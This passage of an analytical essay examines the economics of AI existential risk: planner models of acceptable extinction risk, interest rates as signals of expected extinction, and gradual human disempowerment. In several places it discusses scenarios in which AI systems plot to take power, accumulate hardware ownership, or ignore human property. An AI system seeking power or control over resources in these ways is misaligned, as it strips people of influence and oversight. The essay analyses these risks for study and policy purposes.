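The 0.28% is far below the 4.9% that Jones's planner accepts with γ = 2, even though Growiec and Prettner assume less risk aversion and three times as much growth from AI. The gap comes mostly from how highly they value life. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living, which would put that level at roughly a dollar a year. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption in their model, compared with 6 in Jones's. If we put Jones's value into their comparison and change nothing else, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

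Their conclusion that a sensible planner would refuse nearly any risk is much less robust than it looks. They vary risk aversion, growth and the discount rate, but this also changes the implied value of life, which reaches about 47,000 years of consumption with γ = 2. With log utility, the value is a more believable 11 years or so, and their planner accepts an immediate risk of up to 45%.

They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make a takeover safe. With log utility, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year forever. Consumption in this world grows by 30% a year, so giving up 87.5% of it would put people about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. The first few years would be the hardest, because people would have to live on an eighth of today's consumption.

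Their point about delayed danger also matters for Jones's model. In his case with γ = 2 and 10% growth, if AI left a lasting extinction hazard of only 0.1% a year, the one-off risk that the planner would accept on top of it would fall from 4.9% to almost zero.

### Could faster growth make people safer?

All these comparisons treat a world without advanced AI as safe. Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner dispute this in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They argue that if the world is already dangerous, halting technological development there could be the riskiest choice.

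They assume that each level of technology has its own yearly hazard. The total danger is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Suppose the world has to get through a stage of technology with a hazard of 1% a year. The risk of extinction is 39% if this takes 50 years, but 22% if progress is twice as fast and it takes 25.

If technology never becomes safe, extinction is certain in the long run however fast it advances. If it eventually becomes safe, faster progress means fewer dangerous years. Either way, faster progress doesn't reduce the chance of long-term survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

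They then explain why the hazard might fall. A society with technology level A consumes a fraction x of what it could and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning dangerous processes or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is proportional to A^α · x^β, where β is larger than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, suppose technology becomes 100 times as productive. If society still consumes everything it can, the hazard also rises 100-fold. If it consumes only a twentieth, people are five times as rich as before and the hazard is a quarter of what it was.

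People become willing to make this sacrifice as they get richer, because more consumption adds little and they value their lives more. The same mechanism makes Jones's planner cautious when γ is above 1. The hazard therefore rises at first and later falls, and growth brings the safer period sooner. In an abstract from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

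If the world without AI has an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year and AI would remove it, the acceptable one-off risk in Jones's model roughly doubles, from 4.9% to 9.6%, with γ = 2 and 10% growth. Growiec and Prettner agree that AI could reduce other dangers, such as pandemics, but note that it could also make them worse. They expect the danger from AI itself to be much larger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is convincing for growth in general, but less so for AI, because it requires everything that affects safety to speed up together, as they acknowledge. Suppose it takes 20 years of research to learn how to control advanced AI, however fast AI improves, and that the risk is 1% a year from when AI becomes dangerous until we learn to control it. The total risk is then 5% if AI becomes dangerous in year 15, but 14% if it becomes dangerous in year 5.

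*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, a few years of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable. Some danger may also come from developing a technology rather than from living with it. If switching on the first superintelligence carries a 5% risk whenever it happens, doing it sooner doesn't lower the risk, which can be avoided only by never switching it on.

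The argument also holds only if governments respond sensibly to danger. One commenter in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Aschenbrenner warned in the original version of the paper that if the danger rises quickly with the size of the economy and research soon runs out of good ideas, "it may be impossible to avert an eventual existential catastrophe".

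### When the planner doesn't know the risk

These models take the risk of extinction as an input, but nobody knows what that risk is. In Jones's second model, this uncertainty makes no difference to a planner who has to decide today and can never learn more. For that planner, a technology that is equally likely to have a 0% or a 10% chance of killing everyone is as good or bad as one with a 5% chance.

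The planner's best choice depends heavily on whether they can wait and learn more about the risk. Jones cites *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, which shows that it can be best to adopt such technologies slowly if the harm is hard to reverse. Extinction is the clearest case because it is permanent, while a society that adopts too late can still catch up.

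Jones's well-being numbers for γ = 2 and 10% growth can be used to estimate the value of waiting. Never adopting the technology gives 325. Adopting it today with a 5% average risk gives 0.95 × 341.7, or about 324.6, so the planner would narrowly refuse. But if five years of testing would reveal whether the true risk is 0% or 10%, the planner could wait and adopt the technology only if it proved safe, which gives about 331.8 on average. The improvement over never adopting is more than 40% of the gain from getting a perfectly safe AI immediately.

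Waiting is worth less if testing reveals little or a rival adopts the technology in the meantime. Jones says at the end of the 2023 paper that it may be best to wait until safety research has reduced the risk as far as it can.

### Late gains and early dangers

Jones returned to the subject in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, which the Journal of Economic Perspectives published in summer 2026. According to a note in Huxiu's translation, he finished the article before Anthropic approached him about a job. He has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June.

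He argues that AI will probably take decades to transform the economy, because production is a chain of tasks and the weakest link limits the whole. In one version of the model, the economy has two equally important tasks, E and H, which both start at 1, and output is

Y = 2 / (1/E + 1/H)

Output only doubles if AI makes E infinitely productive and leaves H unchanged, but it falls by 82% if somebody uses AI to disable 90% of E. This is why Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits but "may actually speed up the risks". His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

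The timing matters because, under the rule from his first model, the yearly hazard must be less than a sixth of the growth AI brings. The limit is 1.67% at 10% growth, but 0.08% if weak links hold AI's contribution down to half a percentage point a year. A planner should then be far more cautious in the early decades, unless AI starts saving lives before it makes people much richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the journal's managing editor, highlights this possibility from the article and suggests that better health could matter more than the extra growth.

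### What death and survival are worth

Jones sets the well-being of the dead at zero. This is only a choice of scale, because he adjusts the rest of the utility function so that a year of life is still worth six years of consumption. He also uses what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves as a guide to a risk that threatens everyone at once, and this step is doubtful.

In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could justify more caution. If the planner thinks extinction is twice as bad as the model assumes, the acceptable risk with γ = 2 and 10% growth halves to 2.4%. But Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will make the actual decision, and that such people seem unusually willing to take risks.

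The models also assume that the survivors receive the gains. In Jones's second model, everyone's consumption grows by 10% a year, and there are no owners, workers or governments who might keep the money. If 10% growth raised a typical person's consumption by only 3% a year, compared with 2% without AI, that person should accept a 1.5% risk of extinction instead of 4.9%.

Losing influence could cancel the whole gain from AI. Suppose that after adopting AI, people who survive have a 60% chance of staying in control and enjoying 10% growth, and a 40% chance of losing control and consuming half as much as they would have without AI. Average well-being among the survivors is then 0.6 × 341.7 + 0.4 × 300, or about 325, the same as without AI. The planner therefore shouldn't accept any risk of extinction, even without counting the value of freedom itself.

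## Interest rates and share prices when nobody may be left to collect

Jones's planner weighs growth against the risk of extinction on behalf of everyone. People face the same risk when they decide how much to save, and their decisions help set interest rates. Some economists therefore look to financial markets for evidence of whether investors expect AI to transform the economy or end humanity.

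### Money after extinction

A bond that pays $100 in 2036 has value today only because its owner might be able to spend the $100. If everyone is dead by then, the payment is worthless, even if a computer still makes it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) adds this to the standard theory of asset prices by giving any payment after extinction a value of zero.

They show that the price ratio of two assets that pay out on the same date then depends only on the futures in which people survive. Suppose that, if survival were certain, the bond would cost $75 and a claim on a company's 2036 profits would cost $60. If investors come to see a 20% chance of extinction before 2036 and change no other belief, the prices fall to $60 and $48. The bond still costs 1.25 times as much as the claim, so an observer can't learn anything about the danger by comparing the two.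 The interest rate can be informative because it compares money in 2036 with money today.

A bond is also worthless to an owner who survives but whose government no longer honours it, so its price reflects the influence condition as well as the survival condition.

### Why abundance and extinction both raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push interest rates up, whether they expected it to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People have less reason to save this year if they expect to be much richer or dead next year, so borrowers must offer more interest to persuade them to lend.

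A simple version of their argument is

r = ρ + h + γg

where r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Impatience is ρ, the extinction hazard is h, the growth rate of consumption is g, and γ is risk aversion, as in Jones's models. Savers want compensation for waiting, for the chance that they never get to spend the money, and for receiving it when they need it less. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, the rule gives:

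| What investors expect | Impatience | Hazard | Growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Fast growth | 1% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Ordinary growth and danger | 1% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

An interest rate of 8% could reflect either a 5% annual risk of extinction, which amounts to a 40% chance within ten years, or 7% growth with no such risk. An economist who saw that rate couldn't tell which outcome investors expected. A rate near 3% suggests that the marginal investor, whose trades set the price, expects neither soon.

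Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that raises world growth above 30% a year, which would push the real interest rate to about 31%. When they first published their argument online in January 2023, real rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. They estimated that if markets were wrong, investors were forgoing at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

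They compared interest rates with professional growth forecasts from up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. If γ is one half, 30% growth would still put the rate near 16%. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in rates, so the rule leaves most of those changes unexplained.

Their evidence on how the risk of death affects saving and education comes mainly from risks to individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People who expect to die young may still save for their children, but extinction would also remove that reason to save.

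The evidence on dangers that everyone shares is much thinner. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, people tended to save less where fear of nuclear war was greater. (The 2023 draft also lists American surveys as support, but reports the opposite correlation for them.)

### High share prices are no evidence of safety

A share pays nothing useful after extinction, but its price can still rise sharply as the risk of extinction grows. Suppose an AI company will pay its shareholders $50 a share if AI remains a modest tool. If it builds superintelligence instead, there is a 90% chance that it pays $1,000 a share and a 10% chance that everyone dies. If we ignore interest and risk aversion, the switch from the first case to the second raises the share's value from $50 to $900 and the chance of extinction from zero to 10%.

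Falling share prices are hard to interpret too. If dividends grow forever at the same rate as consumption, the saving rule implies that

price / dividend = 1 / (r − g) = 1 / (ρ + h + (γ − 1)g)

With ρ = 1% and γ = 2, a share costs 33 times its dividend if growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction. An extinction risk of 1% a year lowers the price to 25 times the dividend. Growth of 10% with no extinction risk lowers it more, to 9 times, because savers who expect to be rich place little value on future dividends.

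Chow and colleagues give other reasons to distrust share prices as a guide. The company that builds transformative AI may be privately owned, may have promised to limit its profits, or may lose them to a government that nationalises it.

Investors may also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI, as they do in the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). In that model, a 1% probability of a singularity roughly doubles the price-dividend ratio of AI shares compared with that of other shares. The risk of extinction offsets part of this premium because investors can't collect on the insurance if they are dead.

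### A bet that never pays its winner

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price usually serves as an estimate of the event's probability. But a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2050 is worth nothing to a buyer, whether they think the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%, because nobody would be left to collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives is worth as much as a safe bond that pays $1 on the same date, since both have value only if humanity survives. Prices would therefore imply a zero probability of extinction whatever traders believed.

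Forecasting contests have the same problem. Suppose a contest penalizes each forecaster by the square of their error. A forecaster who thinks extinction has a 10% chance, and says so, loses 0.01 points if humanity survives. A forecaster who answers zero loses nothing if humanity survives, and nobody is left to apply the penalty if it doesn't. The best strategy is therefore to answer zero, although conscientious forecasters may ignore the incentive.

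A pessimist can get around this by borrowing money now. At a real interest rate of 2.91%, $1,000 grows to about $1,330 in ten years. Someone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of dying out in that time, and who would otherwise consider 2.91% fair, should be willing to borrow $1,000 today and repay up to $1,480 if people are still around, which is a real interest rate of about 4%. But because the borrower plans to spend the money, the lender would probably charge at least an extra percentage point for the risk of default, which would eliminate the pessimist's gain.

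Bets on smaller disasters work better. Most people would survive a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, and could collect their winnings if markets and courts still worked. But such bets can't show how likely traders think such a disaster is to go on to kill everyone.

### Real interest rates in late 2026

The ten-year real yield on US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). At the end of 2022 it was 1.6%. The 30-year real rate had reached its highest level in 20 to 25 years by March 2026, when Halperin put it at 2.75% in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He thought this was still within the historical range and far below what transformative AI would imply. He said market prices didn't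 seem to reflect the beliefs of people in San Francisco, who were investing tens of billions of dollars in the expectation of another industrial revolution.

Rates this low are good evidence that investors don't expect 30% economic growth soon. They are weaker evidence about how capable AI will become, since investors may agree with Moll and Imas that AI's capabilities can explode without double-digit economic growth.

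Rates are also a poor guide to extinction risks of the size most experts estimate. Assuming rapid AI progress, the Institute's median expert gave a 5% chance by 2050 of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Even if every such catastrophe meant extinction, the hazard would average about 0.2% a year and add 0.2 percentage points to the real rate. The ten-year real yield rose by more than that in ten days in November, from 2.63% to 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Nobody could therefore detect the effect in the yield, even if every investor agreed with the median expert.

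If all investors shared Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, real yields would be at least one percentage point higher. They have risen by slightly more than that since 2022, but there are more ordinary explanations. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) attributes the rise to the US budget deficit. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expect more growth, according to *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026). AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which can raise rates even if nobody expects abundance or extinction.

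### Yields have fallen around AI releases

The saving rule predicts that yields would rise when a better model came out if faster AI progress made investors expect much more growth or much more danger. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They found that yields on some long-term US government bonds instead fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks.

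The study used Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast date moved closer, but not around the 13 where it moved away. The overall result is statistically significant for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not for 30 days after correcting for testing many bonds at once.

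In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or a world so abundant that money no longer matters. It would be odd for investors to respond to faster AI progress by expecting slower growth or thinking an extreme outcome less likely, and Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible.

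A change in investors' estimates of the probability of an extreme outcome cannot by itself explain why yields moved. Such a change would not affect the price ratio between an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond with the same payment date, but the ratio moved for longer-term bonds.

"Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but the paper's four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise and news from the Federal Reserve explained none, so Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

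### Who buys the bonds

The saving rule treats everyone as one person, but AI could make shareholders rich while the people who buy bonds get poorer. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has modelled this. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

The saving rule roughly shows why if g is the growth in bond buyers' own consumption. If they expect it to shrink by 1% a year, the rate is 1% + 0% − 1% = 0%, however fast the economy grows. If they expect it to shrink by 3% a year and also see a 5% annual risk of extinction, the rate is 1% + 5% − 3% = 3%, the same as in ordinary times. Interest rates could therefore be normal even when bond buyers expect both a steep fall in their living standards and a large risk of death.

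Uncertainty about growth can also lower rates, because people save more when they might end up poor. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this and list other exceptions. If people care only about being richer than their neighbours, or if new products keep extra money useful, fast growth might not raise rates. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases, so the theory links rates more firmly to extinction risk than to growth.

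The risk of extinction raises interest rates only if investors think about it and act on it, and some large investors have no reason to. A pension fund that owes its members $1 billion in 2056 can buy bonds that pay $1 billion in 2056. If everyone dies first, the fund loses the payment but no longer owes anyone a pension. It therefore has no need to demand more interest, even if its managers think extinction is likely.

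Other investors could bet on higher rates by selling borrowed bonds and buying them back later at a lower price. At a real rate of 2.75%, a promise of $100 in 30 years costs $44. If the rate jumped to 8%, the price would fall to $10. A trader who expected this could profit, but only if others became frightened while there was still time to spend the money. If they stayed calm until the end, the trader would never profit, even after correctly predicting extinction.

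## Economies in which people live on without influence

Investors can also lose their money without anyone dying, if the influence condition fails. In the takeover stories of *AI 2027* and the Centre for Future Generations, AI systems plot to take power from people. People could also lose influence without a plot, if the institutions that serve them gradually stop needing them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a detailed case for this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. A country that starves its workers, for instance, soon loses its tax revenue and its army. They think people find it hard to see how much this dependence matters "because we have never seen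 its absence".

### How the pressure to serve people weakens

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy. Firms produce coffee because people will pay for it, and people can pay mainly because they earn wages. If AI does the work, less money reaches workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want.

Competition also pushes firms to let AI make decisions. A company whose managers review every investment may lose to one whose AI decides in seconds. AI workers are cheap to copy, and employers don't owe them a minimum wage or social security contributions. The expectation of automation also encourages it. If students think AI will soon read X-rays, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will have more reason to buy the AI.

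Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. People can also threaten a revolution, and soldiers can refuse to fire on them. A state that taxes AI companies and uses machines as police is free of most of these constraints. It might still hold elections, but the winners could depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing laws mean.

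The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas spread from person to person, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their community fails, which limits how harmful it can become. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading even if no human community survived.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's chatbot developed a moody persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

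Losses in one area can speed up losses in the others. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same to remove limits on automation. Attempts to repair these losses can also backfire. If the state taxes AI and supports everyone, people have an income, but the state gains leverage over them while their influence on it shrinks. If the state restricts manipulative AI content to protect people, it gains control over what they read.

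In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of the economy and their say in it shrink. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and this could end in extinction. The paper quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that kills everyone, for example through pollution or war. On this view, losing influence in one decade lowers people's chance of surviving the next, so a forecaster can't estimate p and q separately.

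### Capital without labour

Rudolf Laine reached a similar conclusion by asking what money will buy after AGI. In an essay he later reworked with Luke Drago as a chapter of a longer series, he argued that capital will matter more than it does now. A rich investor today can't easily turn money into results, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often care about things other than pay. Once a program can do a star researcher's work, anyone with enough chips can run a thousand copies of it.

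Laine expects AI to take away the bargaining power that most people get from their work, and to close the usual ways for unknown people to gain power, such as founding a company or making a discovery. As in Trammell and Patel's essay, people's standing would then depend on what their families owned before AGI. In his best case, society resembles Norway, but richer, more unequal and completely static. In his worst case, resources slowly shift from people to AI until humanity dies out.

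*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a country that gets its income from AI to a rentier state, which gets its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people. Such a state earns nothing extra by educating them. Drago and Laine therefore argue that teaching jobs would not be safe even if parents always wanted human teachers, because the government would have lost its financial reason to fund schools.

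They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs people to run its army and its ministries, and the oil eventually runs out. They also doubt that firms would need human customers, because companies could sell chips, energy and robots to each other and to governments.

They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. But a high share of revenue from AI companies would be an ambiguous sign, because a government that taxed AI heavily and shared the proceeds would also have a high share.

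In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine's original essay, Scott Alexander questions whether today's fortunes will matter after AGI. AI might kill everyone, or it might change the world so much that "normal property relations will lose all meaning". In a hopeful version, benevolent superintelligences level out human inequalities. Alexander isn't optimistic about this, because companies and governments will want their AIs to obey them.

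He thinks it "pretty likely" that governments will intervene. Voters may tolerate large fortunes while capitalism drives growth, but they may be less generous towards immortal plutocrats who no longer do anything. Taxes that kept the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate would eventually shrink the fortunes relative to the economy.

This is a good objection to Laine's prediction of permanent inequality, which depends on property rights lasting, but it is a much weaker answer to his point about bargaining power. Alexander suggests asking the US government to check whether AI companies instruct their models to obey the company or the government when the two conflict. Changing that instruction would help voters only while the government answered to them, and a government with an obedient AI workforce would need voters less.

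### Growth that goes to AI systems

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a September 2026 paper by Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka, puts a loss of ownership into an economic model. Output is

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

where K is physical capital, including chips and robots, H is human thinking and AI is software. F combines machines with thinking, and G combines the human and artificial kinds of thinking. Once AI can do every essential task, the scarce input is hardware. As in Restrepo's model, human work then earns a vanishing share of income. So does the software, which its owners can copy onto any available machine, and the share of physical capital approaches 100%.

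If people own the hardware and the software, all this income reaches someone human, and the remaining problem is inequality. Growiec and colleagues then let AI systems own a fraction ζ of the hardware, so that people's income from it before tax is

(1 − ζ) · r · K

where r is the return on capital. Companies might let AI systems manage their own earnings to keep up with competitors, or the systems might take control by force. In the "dual human–TAI economy" (TAI is transformative AI), AI systems respect human property but accumulate their own faster. Over time ζ approaches 1. The economy accelerates, and AI systems capture the gains from the acceleration.

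Suppose people start with an income of 99 that grows by 2% a year, and AI systems start with an income of 1 that grows by 20% a year.

| | People's income | AI systems' income | Total | Total growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99 | 1 | 100 | 2.2% |
| After 30 years | 179 | 237 | 417 | 12.3% |

Growth in total output rises from about 2% to 12% a year, while people's income grows at 2% throughout and their share of the total falls from 99% to 43%. People still end up 81% richer than at the start, so their disempowerment is relative. If AI systems' demand for land and energy also doubled the real cost of what people buy, an income of 179 would buy only what about 90 bought at the start, and people would be poorer than before even though the economy had quadrupled in size.

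Inequality statistics could also be misleading. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality among people may fall as AI systems' share rises, because the human part of the economy starts to resemble the old economy. A government that tracked GDP and the Gini coefficient could see both improve while people lost nearly all their economic weight.

In the model, income that goes to AI systems affects a country's people the same way as income that goes to foreign owners. Gross national income already leaves out profits that go abroad. A version that also left out income kept by AI systems would show growth of 2% throughout the example.

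Growiec and colleagues describe a third case, in which AI systems ignore human property and set people's incomes "potentially at zero". They admit that their "humble redistribution policies" would then be irrelevant. Just before the policy analysis, they state that it assumes humanity avoids such a takeover, and the abstract limits their main recommendation to a world with "human-aligned" AI. The paper makes this assumption clear, but it gives the policies far more space than the futures in which they would fail.

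### Changing what counts as value

If output is a poor guide to human welfare, economists could instead measure how much a policy or product adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Ruan (2026) proposes this definition of value in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. The measure covers health, relationships and agency, among other things, and accounts for who benefits. GDP and prices remain as partial signals.

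Like Kulveit, Ruan worries that an AI system can create the wants that it then satisfies. The theory also sets minimum levels, and gains elsewhere can't make up for falling below them. In the example above, a large enough loss of agency would count as a failure even though people were 81% richer. Under a simple average of income and agency, enough extra income could offset the loss.

The theory has no formula, and Ruan leaves the minimum levels and the choice of dimensions to a legitimate decision procedure. But a society whose members had lost their influence might no longer have such a procedure. A better measure could warn people earlier, but the warning would help only if they could still act on it.

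For now, Ruan counts only human flourishing and the condition of the planet, and says the theory would need revising if there were credible evidence that AI systems can have welfare. If AI systems could enjoy what they bought, some of the income shown as 237 in the table might count as a benefit to someone, but the people who had lost their influence would be no better off.

### Could people keep their influence?

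AI might help people defend their interests. Drago and Laine want AI that is loyal to individual users, and Kulveit and colleagues list "AI delegates" among possible remedies. Such a delegate could read a 2,000-page bill overnight, explain to a voter how it affects her, and negotiate for her with an agency that works too fast for any human to keep up.

This would help with the problem that people are slow and easily confused. It would help less with the problem that nobody needs them, because an agency with no reason to bargain with a voter has no reason to bargain with her delegate either. Companies would also have loyal AI systems, and probably more of them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people can gradually lose influence even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this.

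Voters could instead act early, while governments still depend on them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents. It considers the objection that these corporations would speed up disempowerment, and replies in part that AI will become more important to the economy anyway and that the remedies for some kinds of disempowerment "will be political".

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people are likely to resist losing influence. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and show society heading for catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies, reinterpreted them and changed their course. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before it arrives, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can start a run that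 makes it fail. So resistance might prevent a slow loss of influence but bring serious conflict instead.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that competition could undermine it. If only some countries limit AI, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and to need international coordination. The disagreement is about whether people can coordinate before those who hold back fall behind their competitors. Jedlička's historical examples show that people sometimes can, but in all of them the economy still needed human workers.

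### What oil states can and can't show

The closest thing to a test of these arguments comes from countries that depend on oil income. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades, and each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109.

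So a government that doesn't depend on its people's taxes may still treat them well. But Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil states provide generous welfare when an organised movement with potential mass support threatens to overthrow them. In their main statistical test, secondary school enrolment over the 15 years after such a threat began was 15 percentage points higher in oil-rich countries that faced one than in those that didn't. They don't expect separatist movements to have this effect, since rulers usually respond to them with force.

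Rulers choose welfare partly because repression can fail, for example if the security forces change sides. Obedient machine police would remove much of that risk, and with it one reason to provide welfare. Oman is also a real example of welfare without much influence, because its people gained clinics and schools under a sultan they couldn't vote out.

Democracies may do better. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies avoided this. Norway had a stable democracy and an effective civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This supports building strong institutions before AI replaces most workers, although Norway never had to manage without its people's labour.

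Political scientists also disagree about how much harm oil does. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, accept that most published studies find that oil hurts democracy, but point to credible ones that find no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or even a benefit. They argue that any such curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while producing a lot of oil. If Smith and Waldner are right, the record of oil states gives only weak support to the idea that governments neglect people they don't need.

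But the comparison could also understate the danger. Every oil state has relied on human soldiers, officials and oil workers, whereas the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment* is about governments that don't need people, which have never existed. The argument from incentives is plausible, but nobody yet knows how strong the effect would be or how long laws and habits would hold it back.

Direct evidence about AI is scarce and concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of "situational disempowerment" in how people use chatbots in practice. For example, a person working with an AI might produce work that expresses different values from those people would express without it. If such teams outcompete people who work alone, important work could drift away from human values before AI systems act independently. A person who relies too heavily on a chatbot can still vote,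 however, and the paper distinguishes situational disempowerment from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest more relevant measurements, including AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Either could rise for harmless reasons, since a company may hand over routine choices and keep the power to reverse them. It would be more worrying if people formally kept that power but could no longer use it without going bankrupt.

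## When leaving out extinction changes the best plan

Kulveit and colleagues make the loss of human influence their subject, while most of the other authors in this table leave it out.

| Case | Are people alive? | Who owns and governs? | How the authors disclose this | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo's growth model | Always | People own the machines, and somebody enforces this | A footnote on ownership, nothing on survival | None |
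| Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for Anthropic | Always | Households own capital, and a government taxes them | The paper's first caveat and a disclaimer on the web page | None |
| Trammell and Patel on capital | Always | Private owners, in a democracy that may need defending | They discuss democracy, but not extinction or AI takeover | None |
| Jacobs and Imas on policy | Yes, with or without work | Governments run the policies, which can strengthen people's agency | The abstract describes scenarios by how much work is left | None in the abstract |
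| Two scenario exercises | In all ten of the Centre's endings and one of two in *AI 2027* | People in most endings, AI systems in the rest | The stories show it | None for the endings |
| The Dallas Fed's chart | On three lines of four | Not covered | One line shows extinction | No number |
| Jones's models | Depends on the plan | Everyone shares the gains | The equations include it | Yes, with invented risks |
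| Chow and colleagues on interest rates | Investors may expect extinction | Governments honour their bonds | The theory includes it | A risk to infer from rates |
| Kulveit and colleagues | At first, but perhaps not later | People gradually lose both | It is their subject | They quote one estimate |

The four works at the top, which deal most directly with wages, taxes and transfers, assume that people survive whatever AI does and give no probability for this. Extinction appears mainly in work with another purpose, such as telling stories about AI or explaining interest rates. Jones is the main exception, because his planner can change humanity's chance of survival and his equations include the effect. But he assumes that survivors keep their property, and none of the nine cases includes the authors' own estimate of the chance that people will still govern.

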